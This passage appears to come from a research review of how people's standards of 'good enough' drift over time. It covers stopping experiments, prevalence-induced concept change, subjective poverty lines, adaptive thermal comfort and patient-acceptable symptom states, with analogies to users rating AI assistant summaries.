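People can also act on an aspiration that nobody has stated or assigned. In *To not settle for small losses* (Pang, Blanco and colleagues, 2016), 47 students chose repeatedly between two decks of cards for course credit. One deck always paid 40 points more on the current draw, but choosing it reduced future payoffs from both decks. The researchers subtracted 10 points from every payoff for half of the students. Students who kept choosing that deck ended up losing 5 points per draw in this half and gaining 5 in the other.

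The subtraction didn't change which deck was better, but the share of choices going to the more patient deck rose from 28% to 50%, a large difference (1.16 standard deviations). The students seem to have used zero as a ready-made threshold, treating a small gain as good enough and a small loss as unacceptable. In a second experiment, students facing losses still chose the patient deck more often, even though it was the worse choice. This suggests that losses hadn't simply made them pay closer attention and learn the task better.

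### How standards fall as options run out

*A Linear Threshold Model for Optimal Stopping Behavior* (Baumann, Singmann and colleagues, 2020) studied how quickly people relax their standards during a search. The analysis covered 129 people, recruited online, who each shopped for a plane ticket 200 times. Prices averaged $180 with a standard deviation of $20. Each time, shoppers saw up to ten prices and had to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. If they refused the first nine, they had to take the tenth. They received $4 plus a performance bonus of up to $4.

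Working backward from the last ticket, as Simon's seller would from the deadline, gives best price limits of about $164, $167, $172 and $180 for the sixth to ninth tickets. The limit should therefore rise in larger and larger steps, which means that the shopper's standard should fall faster toward the end. The participants' limits rose in equal steps instead:

tᵢ = a + b·i

Here tᵢ is the limit for ticket i, a sets the starting level and b is the size of each step. This rule fitted almost as well as a model with a separate limit for each position.

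Participants were too lenient early on and too strict later. For example, they accepted the ninth ticket only 28% of the time, when the optimal rate was 50%. Since 28% of tickets cost less than about $168, they behaved roughly as if their limit were $168 instead of $180. On average, they stopped at ticket 4.7, compared with 5.2 for an optimal shopper, and earned only 6% less.

The study also estimated how consistently people applied their limits. The probability of acceptance followed the same S-shaped curve as the acceptance formula, and each dollar below the limit multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.23. Shoppers therefore had about a 74% chance of accepting a ticket $5 below their limit and about an 89% chance of accepting one $10 below. They were noticeably inconsistent about borderline tickets, even with the exact price on the screen.

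In a second experiment, 86 participants shopped where cheap tickets were scarce, 102 where prices followed a roughly normal distribution, and 84 where cheap tickets were plentiful. An optimal shopper would search longest where cheap tickets are plentiful, because further searching is more likely to find one, but participants searched longest where cheap tickets were scarce. Their limits responded to the supply, as Simon suggested, but not enough, so participants stopped too early when cheap tickets were plentiful and too late when they were scarce.

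A third experiment used realistic prices for 60 products sold on Amazon. The researchers analyzed data from 95 people, who saw each product's average price and received $2 plus a bonus of up to $4. After the researchers rescaled the prices by each product's average and spread, the linear rule again fitted well. This is consistent with people scaling their standards to how much each product's price varies, so that $5 off seems like a bargain only for a product whose price rarely moves that much.

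People also seem to respond too weakly to having many candidates still to come. Angelovski and Güth found that participants departed furthest from the optimal thresholds in this situation, mostly by stopping too early.

### Whether practice settles the threshold

The studies appear to disagree about practice, but much of the disagreement may come from what participants knew when they started.

| Study | What participants knew about the options at the start | Effect of practice |
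|---|---|---|
| Caplin and colleagues | A graph of how likely each amount was | No significant effect |
| Baumann and colleagues | The distribution of prices, or each product's average price | No improvement over 200 or 120 rounds |
| Angelovski and Güth | All values from 24 to 123 were equally likely | No significant gain from repeating a task once |
| *Learning When to Stop Searching* | Nothing, not even the highest possible value | Large gains, mostly in the first few games |

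*Learning When to Stop Searching*, by Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues, is the exception. In this study, 6,537 unpaid volunteers played 48,336 games online. They opened up to 7 or 15 boxes one at a time and won only if they stopped at the box with the most money. The best strategy wins 41% of seven-box games for a player who knows nothing about the likely amounts and 62% for one who knows their distribution. Players won less than 41% of the time in their first game, reached that level by about the second, and then came within five to ten percentage points of the informed maximum. The people who kept playing may simply have been better at the game, but the results looked similar among those who played at least seven times.

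It seems that people quickly learn what the options are like and set a workable threshold, but that practice does little to correct the remaining errors. Users of AI assistants have to learn what the options are like again whenever a new model changes the quality of the answers.

A participant's threshold could keep changing for 200 rounds while their average earnings stayed flat, because small changes near the best threshold barely affect earnings. *Optimal or not; depends on the task* gives more direct evidence of whether thresholds settle, because it estimated a threshold separately for each block of trials. Participants started out too cautious and became fairly steady after the tenth block. However, that threshold was the amount of evidence people wanted before answering, not the quality they would accept.

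### From prices to contract summaries

Participants in these experiments who accepted a ticket could not see later offers, so they had to weigh each ticket against what might come next. A user can give the summary a thumbs-up without losing any later options, and so doesn't need to make that comparison. The linear decline in standards may therefore be a poor guide to how people rate a series of answers, although it is more relevant to when they stop asking for another version.

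The stakes were also tiny. Baumann and colleagues' ticket shoppers could earn at most about two cents a round, and they lost roughly a tenth of a cent each time they departed from the optimal strategy. People with so little to lose may not bother to be consistent. With more at stake, a tenant using a contract summary in a dispute with a landlord might judge it by a steadier standard, or might find it harder to judge calmly.

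The ticket shoppers also got unusually good feedback. They learned after every purchase how much they could have saved, whereas someone who approves a summary with the wrong notice period may not discover the error for months, if ever.

The largest difference is that the experimenters used options whose value anyone could check. Caplin and colleagues disguised their dollar amounts as sums because students made almost no mistakes when they saw plain numbers. With checkable values, q in the acceptance formula is known and the perception error b is small, so most of the variation in what people accept must come from the threshold or from random inconsistency. Readers of an essay or a piece of advice have to judge its quality themselves. They may notice a missing clause on one reading and a clear explanation on the next, and so change their verdict even though their standard is the same.

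## Laboratory experiments on the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable

A user who accepts a contract summary in January and rejects it in June may have raised their standard or become better at spotting errors. We can't tell which from the two decisions alone. Psychologists can separate these explanations when they know which items are actually bad, by measuring how often a judge rejects bad items and how often the same judge rejects good ones.

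### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory splits a yes-or-no judgment into two parts. *Sensitivity* is how well a judge can tell two kinds of item apart, and the *criterion* is how much evidence the judge needs before saying yes. Suppose an inspector reads contract summaries and flags those that seem to contain a serious error. Flagging a flawed summary is a hit, and flagging a sound one is a false alarm. An inspector who starts flagging on less evidence will have more hits but also more false alarms, without being any better at telling flawed summaries from sound ones.

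The usual measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here d′ is sensitivity, c is the criterion, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is 1. An inspector who flags 84% of flawed summaries and 16% of sound ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. An inspector who flags 50% of flawed summaries and 2% of sound ones also has a d′ of about 2, but a c of about 1. The second inspector is just as good at telling flawed summaries from sound ones but wants stronger evidence before flagging one. Psychologists call a high criterion conservative and a low one liberal.

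Flagging is the reverse of accepting, so an inspector with a liberal criterion for flagging has a high τ. But the criterion c also depends on the perception error b. If every summary began to look slightly worse than it is, b would fall, and c would change exactly as if τ had risen.

The best criterion depends on how common bad items are and on what each kind of error costs. If the evidence for flawed and for sound summaries follows two bell curves of equal width, the best criterion is

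c = (1/d′) · ln[(share sound × cost of a false alarm) / (share flawed × cost of a miss)]

With a d′ of 2, the best criterion is 0 if flawed and sound summaries are equally common and misses and false alarms are equally bad. If only one summary in ten is flawed, the best criterion rises to 1.10. Compared with a criterion of 0, the inspector then catches only 46% of the flawed summaries instead of 84%, but judges 93% of all summaries correctly instead of 84%. So when bad items become rare, a judge who wants to be right as often as possible should condemn fewer borderline cases. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, however, the best criterion goes back to 0.

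### When bad cases become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues asked 84 Harvard students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short proposals for experiments. At first, a third of the proposals were clearly unethical, a third were ambiguous and a third were harmless, according to earlier raters. For one group, the unethical share then fell to about 4%. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give volunteers a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. For the other group, the mix stayed the same, and these students were as likely to reject an ambiguous proposal at the end as at the start.

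This was the last of seven studies, and the one most like accept-or-reject rating. Five of the others used colored dots on a scale from purple to blue. Each dot appeared for half a second, and the students said whether it was blue.

| Study | People analyzed | Items each person judged | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1,000 dots | Blue dots fell from 50% to 6% | Students called more purplish dots blue |
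| 2 | 39 | 1,000 dots | As in Study 1, but with a warning that blue dots would become rarer | Same shift |
| 3 | 91 | 800 dots | Some students had instructions to stay consistent, and some of those could also win a bonus | Same shift, but smaller with the bonus |
| 4 | 37 | 800 dots | For some students, blue dots fell to 6% all at once | Same shift, whether the fall was sudden or gradual |
| 5 | 22 | 1,000 dots | Blue dots rose from 6% to 50% | Students called fewer dots blue |
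| 6 | 48 | 800 faces | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | Students called more neutral faces threatening |
| 7 | 84 | 240 proposals | Unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4% | Students rejected more ambiguous proposals |

When examples of a category become rare, people widen the category, an effect Levari and colleagues call *prevalence-induced concept change*. Every study had a comparison group that saw a constant mix of examples, and in each of these groups the first and last judgments matched closely, so fatigue and practice can't explain the shift.

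Study 1 had only about ten people in each group, although each made 1,000 judgments. It would be weak evidence by itself, but the other four dot studies, with another 189 participants, found the same shift, or the reverse shift when blue dots became more common.

In Study 3, some students were told to judge a dot the same way if they saw it again. With this instruction alone, the estimated shift was about a quarter larger than without it. When students were also offered the bonus, the shift was about 30% smaller than in the group with neither. But the bonus was only $10 for each of the five most consistent participants, so people with more at stake might resist the shift better.

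*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* (Devine, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) describes a later experiment with the same dots, in which 19% of young adults called a certain purplish dot blue during the first 200 trials and 73% did so during the last 200. In the acceptance formula, that change corresponds to moving τ by about 2.4 units. The shift was smaller for ethics. The share of young adults who would forbid one fairly questionable proposed study rose from 33% to 50%, or about 0.7 units. Devine and colleagues chose both items as illustrations, so they may not be typical.

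Widening a category is sometimes reasonable. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should settle for speckled bananas when yellow ones run out, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. They suggest that people who work to reduce a problem may not notice their own success, because they judge each new case against the milder ones they now see.

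### Feedback can reverse the shift

Visual search researchers had long known of a bias in the opposite direction. In experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for guns and knives in simulated X-ray images of baggage. They missed a much larger share of the weapons when 2% of the bags contained one than when 50% did, mainly because they required stronger evidence before reporting a weapon. Researchers have also found this *low-prevalence effect* in radiologists and trained airport screeners.

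Levari and Wolfe later studied the contradiction together in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021). They suspected that it came from feedback, because Levari's students never learned whether an answer was right, while many participants in search experiments do. To test this, they had people judge blue and purple dots online, once with feedback after every answer and once without. They counted the bluer half of the scale as blue, and in both conditions they reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% after 200 trials.

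The 51 people in the analysis called fewer dots blue after the drop when they had feedback, and more dots blue when they didn't. Their sensitivity hardly changed. A second experiment, in which 48 people sorted rounded shapes from bumpy ones, gave similar results, except that people who had already done the task with feedback didn't widen the category when they later did it without.

The inspector from the earlier example, with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0, shows how this could happen. When half of the summaries are flawed, the inspector makes about 8 misses and 8 false alarms per 100 summaries. When only 10 in 100 are flawed, the inspector makes fewer than 2 misses and about 14 false alarms. An inspector who hears about every error will conclude that they flag too readily. Without feedback, the inspector notices only that they now flag about 23 summaries in 100 instead of 50. They may suspect that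 they have become too lax and start flagging borderline cases.

That explanation can't be complete, at least if people compensate deliberately. The students in Levari's second study knew that blue dots would become rarer, so they had no reason to worry about saying "blue" less often, but their judgments shifted anyway. Knowing the exact proportion may make a difference. In an earlier experiment by Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues, people who were told the share of abnormal cells before each block were less willing to call a cell abnormal when that share was low, even without feedback on their answers.

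Feedback also determines the direction of the shift in visual search. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 80% or 20% of the displays. When Ts were rare, the 106 participants who received feedback missed more of them. The 98 who received no feedback didn't reliably miss more, but they reported more Ts that weren't there.

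Expertise weakens the effect of feedback without removing it. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to identify blast cells, which are often a sign of leukemia, in images of white blood cells. The share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to label a cell a blast, but the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly. The drop in prevalence was smaller than in the dot studies, and "blast cell" has a fairly definite medical meaning, so participants had less room to widen the category.

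### How widely the shift occurs

Much of the later research has tested whether the effect extends to social judgments, where the results are less consistent than for dots. In a 2022 study, 419 young women judged whether computer-generated bodies were overweight. As thin bodies became more common, the women became more likely to call average bodies overweight. The organization Clearer Thinking repeated the study in 2024 with 201 women and found a change in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

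Clearer Thinking doesn't regard its result as strong evidence against the effect, because both studies had the same flaw. The bodies that people disagreed about were in the "overweight" half of the images, which became rare, so participants saw few of them. In the last 200 trials of the repeat study, women in the changing group saw one key borderline body 51 times in total, out of 20,000 images. They called it overweight 16% of the time, compared with 11% in the stable group, but 51 judgments are too few to establish a difference of that size. The original study had more than twice as many participants, which may be why it found a significant effect despite the flaw.

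Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) adapted the ethics study in *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness*. They asked 138 students whether each of 240 short descriptions, such as having few social contacts and tending to withdraw, was part of a mental illness. Students applied the label more readily when descriptions of clear illness became rare, while a group that saw a steady mix showed no change. The effect was small, and the researchers estimate that a study of this size would detect it only about two-thirds of the time.

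Older people's boundaries seem to be more stable. Devine and colleagues compared 60 adults aged 60 or over with 60 aged 18 to 35. The older adults shifted less when they judged dots, and showed no significant shift when they judged research proposals. The share of "blue" judgments for the purplish dot rose from 19% to 73% among the young adults, but only from 30% to 58% among the older ones.

Confidence may help keep judgments stable. In *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Ammalainen and Eppinger had 81 people sort shapes. Those who were more confident before the target shape became rare made fewer false alarms afterward. Confident people may differ in other ways too, so this doesn't show that raising a judge's confidence would steady their judgments.

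Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), question whether the effect is a general feature of human judgment. They argue that it may depend on expectations learned from culture, partly because it seems to occur in judgments of women's bodies but not of men's. The study of young men that they cite only partly supports this example, because it found a shift when muscular bodies became more common, though not when thin ones did.

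Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network to sort numbers into two categories, then tested it where one category was rare. The network correctly identified nearly all items in the common category but only 61% of those in the rare one, so it narrowed the rare category instead of widening it. They conclude that learning from a sequence of examples doesn't by itself produce the widening seen in people. But the network had learned from correct labels, much like a person who receives feedback, and people with feedback also favor the common category. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about people who never learn the right answer.

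The size of the shift varies with the task, the judge and the information available. The evidence is strongest for quick judgments made without feedback, on scales where nobody can say exactly where the boundary belongs. Judgments of "good enough" are usually like this, but outside the laboratory people rarely make hundreds of them in a row.

### What moves the boundary

*Range-frequency theory*, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, holds that people judge an item partly by its position between the lowest and highest items they have seen, and partly by its rank among them:

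judgment = w · (position in the range) + (1 − w) · (rank)

Both parts run from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on the range. Suppose summaries vary in badness from 0 to 100, w is 0.5, and a judge rejects any summary with a judgment above 0.5. If badness is spread evenly, the boundary is at 50. Now suppose the share of summaries worse than 50 falls from 50% to 6%. A summary with a badness of 40 is still 40% of the way along the range, but is now worse than 75% of the summaries. The judgment of it rises from 0.40 to 0.58, so the judge rejects it. The boundary moves to about 35.

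Robson and colleagues' adaptive threshold settles at the median, which corresponds to the extreme case in which only rank counts. This threshold would move the boundary even further, to about 27.

Range-frequency theory also implies that making the rare bad cases more extreme would limit the shift. If the few remaining bad summaries included some with a badness of 200, the ambiguous ones would lie lower in the range, and the boundary would fall only to 42. Levari tested this idea in a 2022 study and, according to Albrecht and Spektor, found that making the rare category more extreme reduced or eliminated the effect.

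A second explanation is that people contrast each item with the last few they saw. In a model by Robert Wilson, which Devine and colleagues applied to their data, the log-odds of answering "blue" depend on the current dot, recent dots and recent answers. In simplified form:

log-odds = bias + β₁ · (this dot) − β₂ · (recent dots) + β₃ · (recent answers)

After a run of purple dots, the next dot seems bluer by contrast. People also tend to repeat their recent answers, and since most of those were "not blue", this makes them less likely to call the next dot blue. The boundary shifts when contrast outweighs repetition.

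This could help explain the age difference, since older adults repeated their answers slightly more in the dot task (0.69 against 0.65 on the model's scale). But the model's estimates showed no notable age difference in the ethics task, where only the young adults shifted significantly. Devine and colleagues suggest that speed may matter too. Older adults took longer to respond, and the shift is weakest for research proposals, which come several seconds apart rather than less than a second apart. If the contrast fades within seconds or minutes, it may have little effect on someone who rates one summary a week.

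Criterion-setting theory, which Michel Treisman and Thomas Williams proposed in 1984, applies similar ideas to the boundary itself. In this theory, the judge moves the boundary after each item, partly toward the average of recent items and partly in the direction that makes repeating the last answer more likely. Mühlbauer, in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, reproduced the color shift in two experiments and found that both this theory and range-frequency theory could predict its size and how it developed over time. The shift alone therefore gives little reason to prefer one theory over the other.

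Mühlbauer also had people judge how similar colors were, without naming a category. These judgments changed too when 90% of the colors came from one category, so at least part of the effect may come from how the items look to people rather than where they draw the line. In the acceptance formula, that part would be a change in b rather than τ.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe describe work by Wolfe in which a block of trials without feedback had no reliable effect on the criterion in the next block. This suggests that the shift without feedback is more a response to the current context than a lasting drift, although none of these experiments retested participants months later.

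The effects of feedback, by contrast, persisted after the feedback stopped. In the blood-cell experiment, novices who had received feedback while blast cells were rare then completed a block without feedback in which half of the cells were blasts. Their criterion averaged 0.83 over the first 60 trials and 0.91 over the last 60, far too conservative for the new mix.

### What would keep the boundary fixed

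A steady mix of good and bad items is the best-supported way to keep judgments stable. In the groups whose mix didn't change, average judgments stayed almost the same over hundreds of trials, without any warning, payment or feedback. This doesn't show that the boundary was in the right place, or that each person judged the same item the same way twice. Users of a steadily improving assistant also don't get the constant mix these experiments provided, because bad answers keep getting rarer.

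Feedback about errors prevents the category from widening, but it doesn't keep the boundary fixed. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, feedback brought different people's ideas of "blue" into line by replacing their own definitions with the experimenters'. But when blue dots became rare, the same people became too reluctant to call a dot blue, and even missed some that were clearly blue. An inspector with good feedback might likewise let serious errors through once they had become uncommon. That could be reasonable if missed errors and false alarms were equally harmful, but a missed notice period can do a tenant far more harm than a needless second look at a sound summary.

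Combining the two might work better than either alone. Lyu and colleagues suggest mixing cases with known answers into a radiologist's normal workload and giving immediate feedback on them. If enough of the added cases were positive, they would also keep the mix from becoming too one-sided. But they would add to the workload, and the researchers note that the effects of occasional feedback are unknown. The method also needs cases with an agreed answer, which are easier to find for tumors than for summaries that are merely good enough.

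## Records of what people accept in ordinary life

Laboratory participants usually make judgments for about an hour, but the contract user's verdicts were five months apart. Researchers in several fields have spent decades recording what people accept over similarly long periods. Economists ask how much income is enough to get by, building engineers ask whether a room is too warm, and doctors ask patients whether they can live with their symptoms. Courts, banks and baseball leagues also keep records of long sequences of yes-or-no decisions.

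### The income people call sufficient

In the 1970s, the Dutch economist Bernard van Praag and colleagues in Leiden began asking people to put a money value on "enough". Kapteyn, van de Geer and van de Stadt used one version, called the *minimum-income question*, in *The Impact of Changes in Income and Family Composition on Subjective Measures* (1985). Respondents named the lowest after-tax family income on which they thought they could make ends meet in their own circumstances.

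People with higher incomes name higher minimums. Van Praag called this *preference drift*, and *Subjective Poverty Line Definitions* (Flik and van Praag, 1991) attributes it to a general tendency to adapt judgments to one's own circumstances. Researchers measure it as the percentage by which the stated minimum rises when income is 1% higher. The value would be 0 if everyone named the same minimum and 1 if the minimum rose in proportion to income. Most studies have found values between 0.4 and 0.7, according to *Changes in the Perception of the Poverty Line During the Depression* (Milanovic and Jovanovic, 1999). At 0.6, a household with twice the income names a minimum about 52% higher.

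The term "preference drift" suggests change over time, but researchers usually estimate it by comparing different households at one time, so the results may have other explanations. Richer households often have larger mortgages and live in more expensive places. People who feel they need more may also work harder to earn more.

Following the same households over time helps with some of these problems. Kapteyn and colleagues interviewed the main breadwinners of 616 Dutch households in March of 1980, 1981 and 1982. They fitted a model much like Cyert and March's averaging rule, in which a household's stated minimum depends on its own present and past incomes and on other people's. Its own incomes had about twice the weight of other people's. The latest year had 64% of the total weight, the year before had 23%, and years more than five years back had almost none.

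By these estimates, a permanent 10% raise would increase a household's stated minimum by about 4% in the first year and 6.6% in the long run. The researchers assumed that if everyone got the same raise, the minimum would eventually rise by the full 10%. They also had to guess whom people compare themselves with, and groups based on age, education and employment were poor guesses.

A rich household may be able to get used to less than the income it calls its minimum. Suppose preference drift is 0.6 and a household with an income of $20,000 names $20,000 as its minimum. A similar household with $40,000 would name about $30,300. If its income fell to that amount, it would in time name about $25,700, and if its income fell again to match, about $23,200. Its income and its stated minimum would be equal only at $20,000, which Kapteyn and colleagues take as the poverty line. On this view, the richer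 household's first answer was a mistake about its own needs. Someone used to an excellent assistant may make the same mistake when they say they could never rely on an average one.

### "Getting along" in the United States

Since 1946, the polling company Gallup has repeatedly asked Americans for the smallest amount of money a family of four needs to "get along" in their community. Fisher (1995), in *Is There Such a Thing as an Absolute Poverty Line Over Time?*, points out that respondents have no way of knowing what others answered five or ten years earlier. Even so, the inflation-adjusted answers rose with average income.

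Estimates of how fast survey answers rose range from about 0.6% to 1.0% for each 1% increase in average income. Robert Kilpatrick found 0.6% for 1957 to 1971, while Lee Rainwater found 1.0% for 1950 to 1986. Some of the disagreement comes from how analysts measure income. Vaughan's *Exploring the Use of the Public's Views to Set Income Poverty Thresholds* reports 0.65% with before-tax incomes and 0.80% with after-tax incomes, from the same survey answers. The estimates also depend on whether analysts use the average answer or the median.

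The US government adjusts its official poverty line only for prices. The line therefore kept the same purchasing power, but by the late 1980s it no longer matched what the public meant by poverty. Extended back to the late 1940s, the line equaled 74% of the median after-tax income of a four-person family, close to the 77% that people said a family needed to get along. By the late 1980s, it had fallen to 41%, while the amount people said a family needed was still 68%. Gallup also asked people in 1989 where they would set the poverty line, and the official line was 20% below their answer.

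Rising needs may explain some of this. Fisher describes family budgets that experts drew up for bare subsistence. One from 1908 included no electricity or transportation, while one from 1960 included electricity for lights, a refrigerator and an iron, as well as 520 public transportation fares. The economist David Hamilton argued in 1962 that cars began as playthings for the rich and became necessities once people organized their lives around them. If a family can no longer hold a job without a car, its minimum has risen, and getting used to comfort has little to do with it. A tenant may likewise need a better contract summary once the landlord has a better assistant too.

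More recent polls suggest that the amount doesn't rise automatically. The average answer rose from just over $52,000 in 2007 (Gallup, 2013) to $58,000 in 2013, which inflation can fully explain. It then rose to $85,000 in 2023 (Evans, 2023, *Americans Say Families Need $85,000 to Get By*). The 2013 answer was worth $75,668 in 2023 dollars, so the real increase over that decade was about 12%.

Respondents' own incomes affect their answers less when the question is about a typical family. In 2023, people earning at least $100,000 said on average that a family needed $100,000, which is 52% more than the $66,000 given by people earning under $40,000. A preference drift of 0.6 would imply a gap of at least 73%, since the first group's incomes are at least 2.5 times the second's. Asking what others need may therefore produce a more uniform standard than asking respondents what they need themselves.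 Asking whether a summary would be good enough for a typical tenant could have the same effect.

### When the standard falls

Russia in the 1990s is a rare recorded case of a standard falling. Milanovic and Jovanovic analyzed 80,826 responses from 29 surveys between March 1993 and September 1996 that asked how much income a person needed for subsistence. The average answer fell from more than 35,000 rubles a month to about 15,000, in March 1993 prices. After allowing for respondents' own incomes, age and location, the researchers estimated that the standard fell by 1.7% a month, enough to halve it in three and a half years.

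Average real income fell by only 14% in the same surveys. The stated minimum fell by about 1.5% for each 1% fall in median income, but a standard that just follows current income shouldn't fall faster than income does. One possible explanation is that Russians were still adjusting to the severe losses of 1991 and 1992. Prices also rose 46-fold during the study, so some respondents may have had trouble judging what a sum of money would buy.

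In Russia, the minimum income respondents stated varied little with their own income. An income 1% higher went with a stated minimum only about 0.14% higher. The survey asked about people in general, which may have made the answers more alike, as in the Gallup polls. Milanovic and Jovanovic also suggest that rich and poor Russians had similar standards because their incomes had been similar until recently.

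The falling standard made hardship look less common. The share of people whose income was below what the public considered the minimum dropped from 90% to under 60%. By the official minimum, which stayed fixed in real terms, the share of people who were poor rose from a third in 1993 to more than half in 1995, then fell to about 40% in late 1996.

People may come to regard a higher income as necessary and still be more satisfied with their lives than they were before their income rose. *People do not adapt* examined German surveys from 1984 to 2015 and British surveys from 1996 to 2017, and found no evidence that life satisfaction adapts to changes in income.

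### The temperature people accept indoors

Engineers once designed most air-conditioned buildings around a model that Povl Ole Fanger published in 1970. It predicts comfort from the body's heat balance, using air temperature, humidity, air movement, clothing and activity. It does not directly use the weather outside. In 1998, Richard de Dear and Gail Brager tested the model on about 21,000 sets of observations from 160 buildings on four continents. Occupants had rated how warm they felt on a seven-point scale from cold to hot while researchers measured the conditions around them.

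In naturally ventilated buildings, the most comfortable indoor temperature rose by about a quarter of a degree Celsius for each degree the outdoor temperature rose. In centrally air-conditioned buildings, it rose by only about 0.04 degrees. Occupants of air-conditioned buildings were about twice as sensitive to changes from their preferred temperature.

People dress more lightly in warm weather and open windows to get a breeze. These changes affect how hot the body gets, so in the acceptance formula they change the room's quality, q, not the threshold. De Dear and Brager estimated that such adjustments explained about half of the effect in naturally ventilated buildings. They attributed the rest mainly to expectations, though controlling a window may itself make people more tolerant. The surveys didn't assign people to buildings at random, so they can't fully separate these causes.

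In 2004, the American engineering society ASHRAE added a version of the relationship to its comfort standard for naturally ventilated buildings:

comfort temperature = 0.31 × (mean monthly outdoor temperature) + 17.8

A range of 3.5°C on either side of the comfort temperature should satisfy 80% of occupants. That range is about 19 to 26°C when the outdoor average is 15°C, and about 23.6 to 30.6°C when it is 30°C. A room at 27°C is therefore too warm by this standard in a cool month but acceptable in a hot one.

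De Dear and Brager derived the 80% range from ratings of warmth rather than yes-or-no answers about acceptability, using an established relationship between a group's average rating and the share of people who are dissatisfied. These ratings don't directly measure acceptance, because a person who feels slightly warm may still find a room perfectly acceptable.

A later European standard estimated how quickly the comfort temperature moves, using a running average of outdoor temperatures in which the latest day counts for 20% and the previous average for 80%. After a lasting change in the weather, the comfort temperature makes half of its adjustment in about three days. This is the same rule as Cyert and March's, applied to weather instead of company performance. Because people can change their clothes overnight, this speed doesn't measure how quickly their expectations change.

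The formula tracks a threshold that moves with the weather, which a building's ventilation can't change, so there is no obvious feedback loop. Air conditioning has more influence on the standard people judge it by. If managers keep an office at almost the same temperature all year, occupants may get used to that and complain about small changes. If managers responded by controlling the temperature even more tightly, they would be meeting a demand they had helped create.

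The evidence for this loop is suggestive. In a 2016 study in China, where many northern homes have central winter heating and many southern ones don't, Maohui Luo and colleagues found that people's expectations of indoor comfort rose easily but were hard to lower. Tight temperature control also seems to bring little benefit. Edward Arens and colleagues compared office surveys in 2010 and found that occupants were no more satisfied in buildings held within the narrowest recommended range than in buildings with a somewhat wider range.

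A developer using the same approach for AI would need an equivalent of outdoor temperature, a variable that predicts users' standards but that the model can't influence. The quality of competing assistants might serve for a while, but the user's past experience with the same assistant would not, because the model influences it.

### The symptoms patients can live with

Doctors often measure whether a treatment has made a patient better, but a patient can improve a lot and still be in too much pain. In 2005, Florence Tubach and colleagues studied 1,362 outpatients with osteoarthritis of the knee or hip. After four weeks on anti-inflammatory drugs, the patients considered their daily activities, pain and physical limitations, and said whether their current state was satisfactory. A "yes" means the patient is in a *patient acceptable symptom state*, or PASS.

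The researchers set the clinical cut-off so that three-quarters of the patients who had said yes had pain scores at or below it. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean more pain, the cut-off was about 32 for knees and 35 for hips. The other quarter of these patients were satisfied even though their pain scores were above the cut-off.

This cut-off differs from τ, and it can move even when nobody's standard has changed. Suppose every patient accepts pain up to 50. If pain scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the satisfied patients have scores from 0 to 50, and the cut-off is 37.5. If a better drug lowers all scores to an even spread from 0 to 40, every patient is satisfied and the cut-off falls to 30. A doctor who saw only the two cut-offs might conclude that patients had become more demanding.

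In Tubach's study, patients who started with more pain had somewhat higher cut-offs, while age, sex and how long they had been ill made little difference. This may be because people who have been in severe pain are content with less relief. But patients who start with severe pain also tend to have more pain left after treatment, which can raise the cut-off even if everyone has the same standard.

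A 2012 study by Tubach and colleagues covered 1,532 patients in seven countries who had one of five rheumatic conditions. The cut-off for pain was about 40, and the values were broadly similar across conditions. The higher figure isn't good evidence of drift, because the patients had different diseases and were asked a different question: whether they would accept staying as they had been over the last 48 hours for the next few months. Both studies lasted only four weeks, which is too short to tell whether a patient's standard holds for years.

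Research on *response shift* looks more directly at changes within a patient. In 1999, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz described how people's ratings of their own health can change because their internal standards, values or idea of good health have changed. A change in internal standards is called *recalibration*. Researchers usually test for it by asking patients after treatment to rate again what their health was like before treatment.

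Suppose a patient rates their fatigue at 6 out of 10 before treatment and at 5 afterward, but now says it was really 8 at the start. The improvement is 1 point using the original starting rating and 3 points using the revised one. The 2-point difference between the two starting ratings is the estimated recalibration. It could also be a memory error, because people who feel better may assume they must once have felt much worse.

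Schwartz and colleagues combined the published estimates in 2006 and found mostly small shifts. Ignoring direction, the shifts averaged 0.32 standard deviations for fatigue, 0.30 for overall quality of life and 0.08 for pain. The direction varied between studies, so these figures can't serve as a general correction.

Recalibration can also occur while the PASS cut-off stays the same. A patient who gets used to pain may give the same pain a lower score and also begin to call it acceptable. The highest score they call acceptable could then stay at 35 even though they tolerate more pain. The same could happen if users rated a summary from 1 to 10 and also said whether it was good enough, because a change in their standards could affect both answers.

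### Decisions that follow one another

Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue (2016) studied how a professional's decision depends on the one before it. They used about 150,000 rulings by US asylum judges, an experiment in which Indian loan officers reviewed real loan applications, and about 1.5 million calls by Major League Baseball umpires.

Approving one case made professionals slightly less likely to approve the next. For asylum judges, the drop was up to 3.3 percentage points. For loan officers, it was up to 8 points when their pay didn't depend on accuracy, and much smaller when they had strong incentives to be right. Umpires were 1.5 points less likely to call a strike after calling one on the previous pitch, and about 3.5 points less likely when the pitch was near the edge of the strike zone. Cameras record where each pitch crosses the plate, so the researchers could check that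 these were errors.

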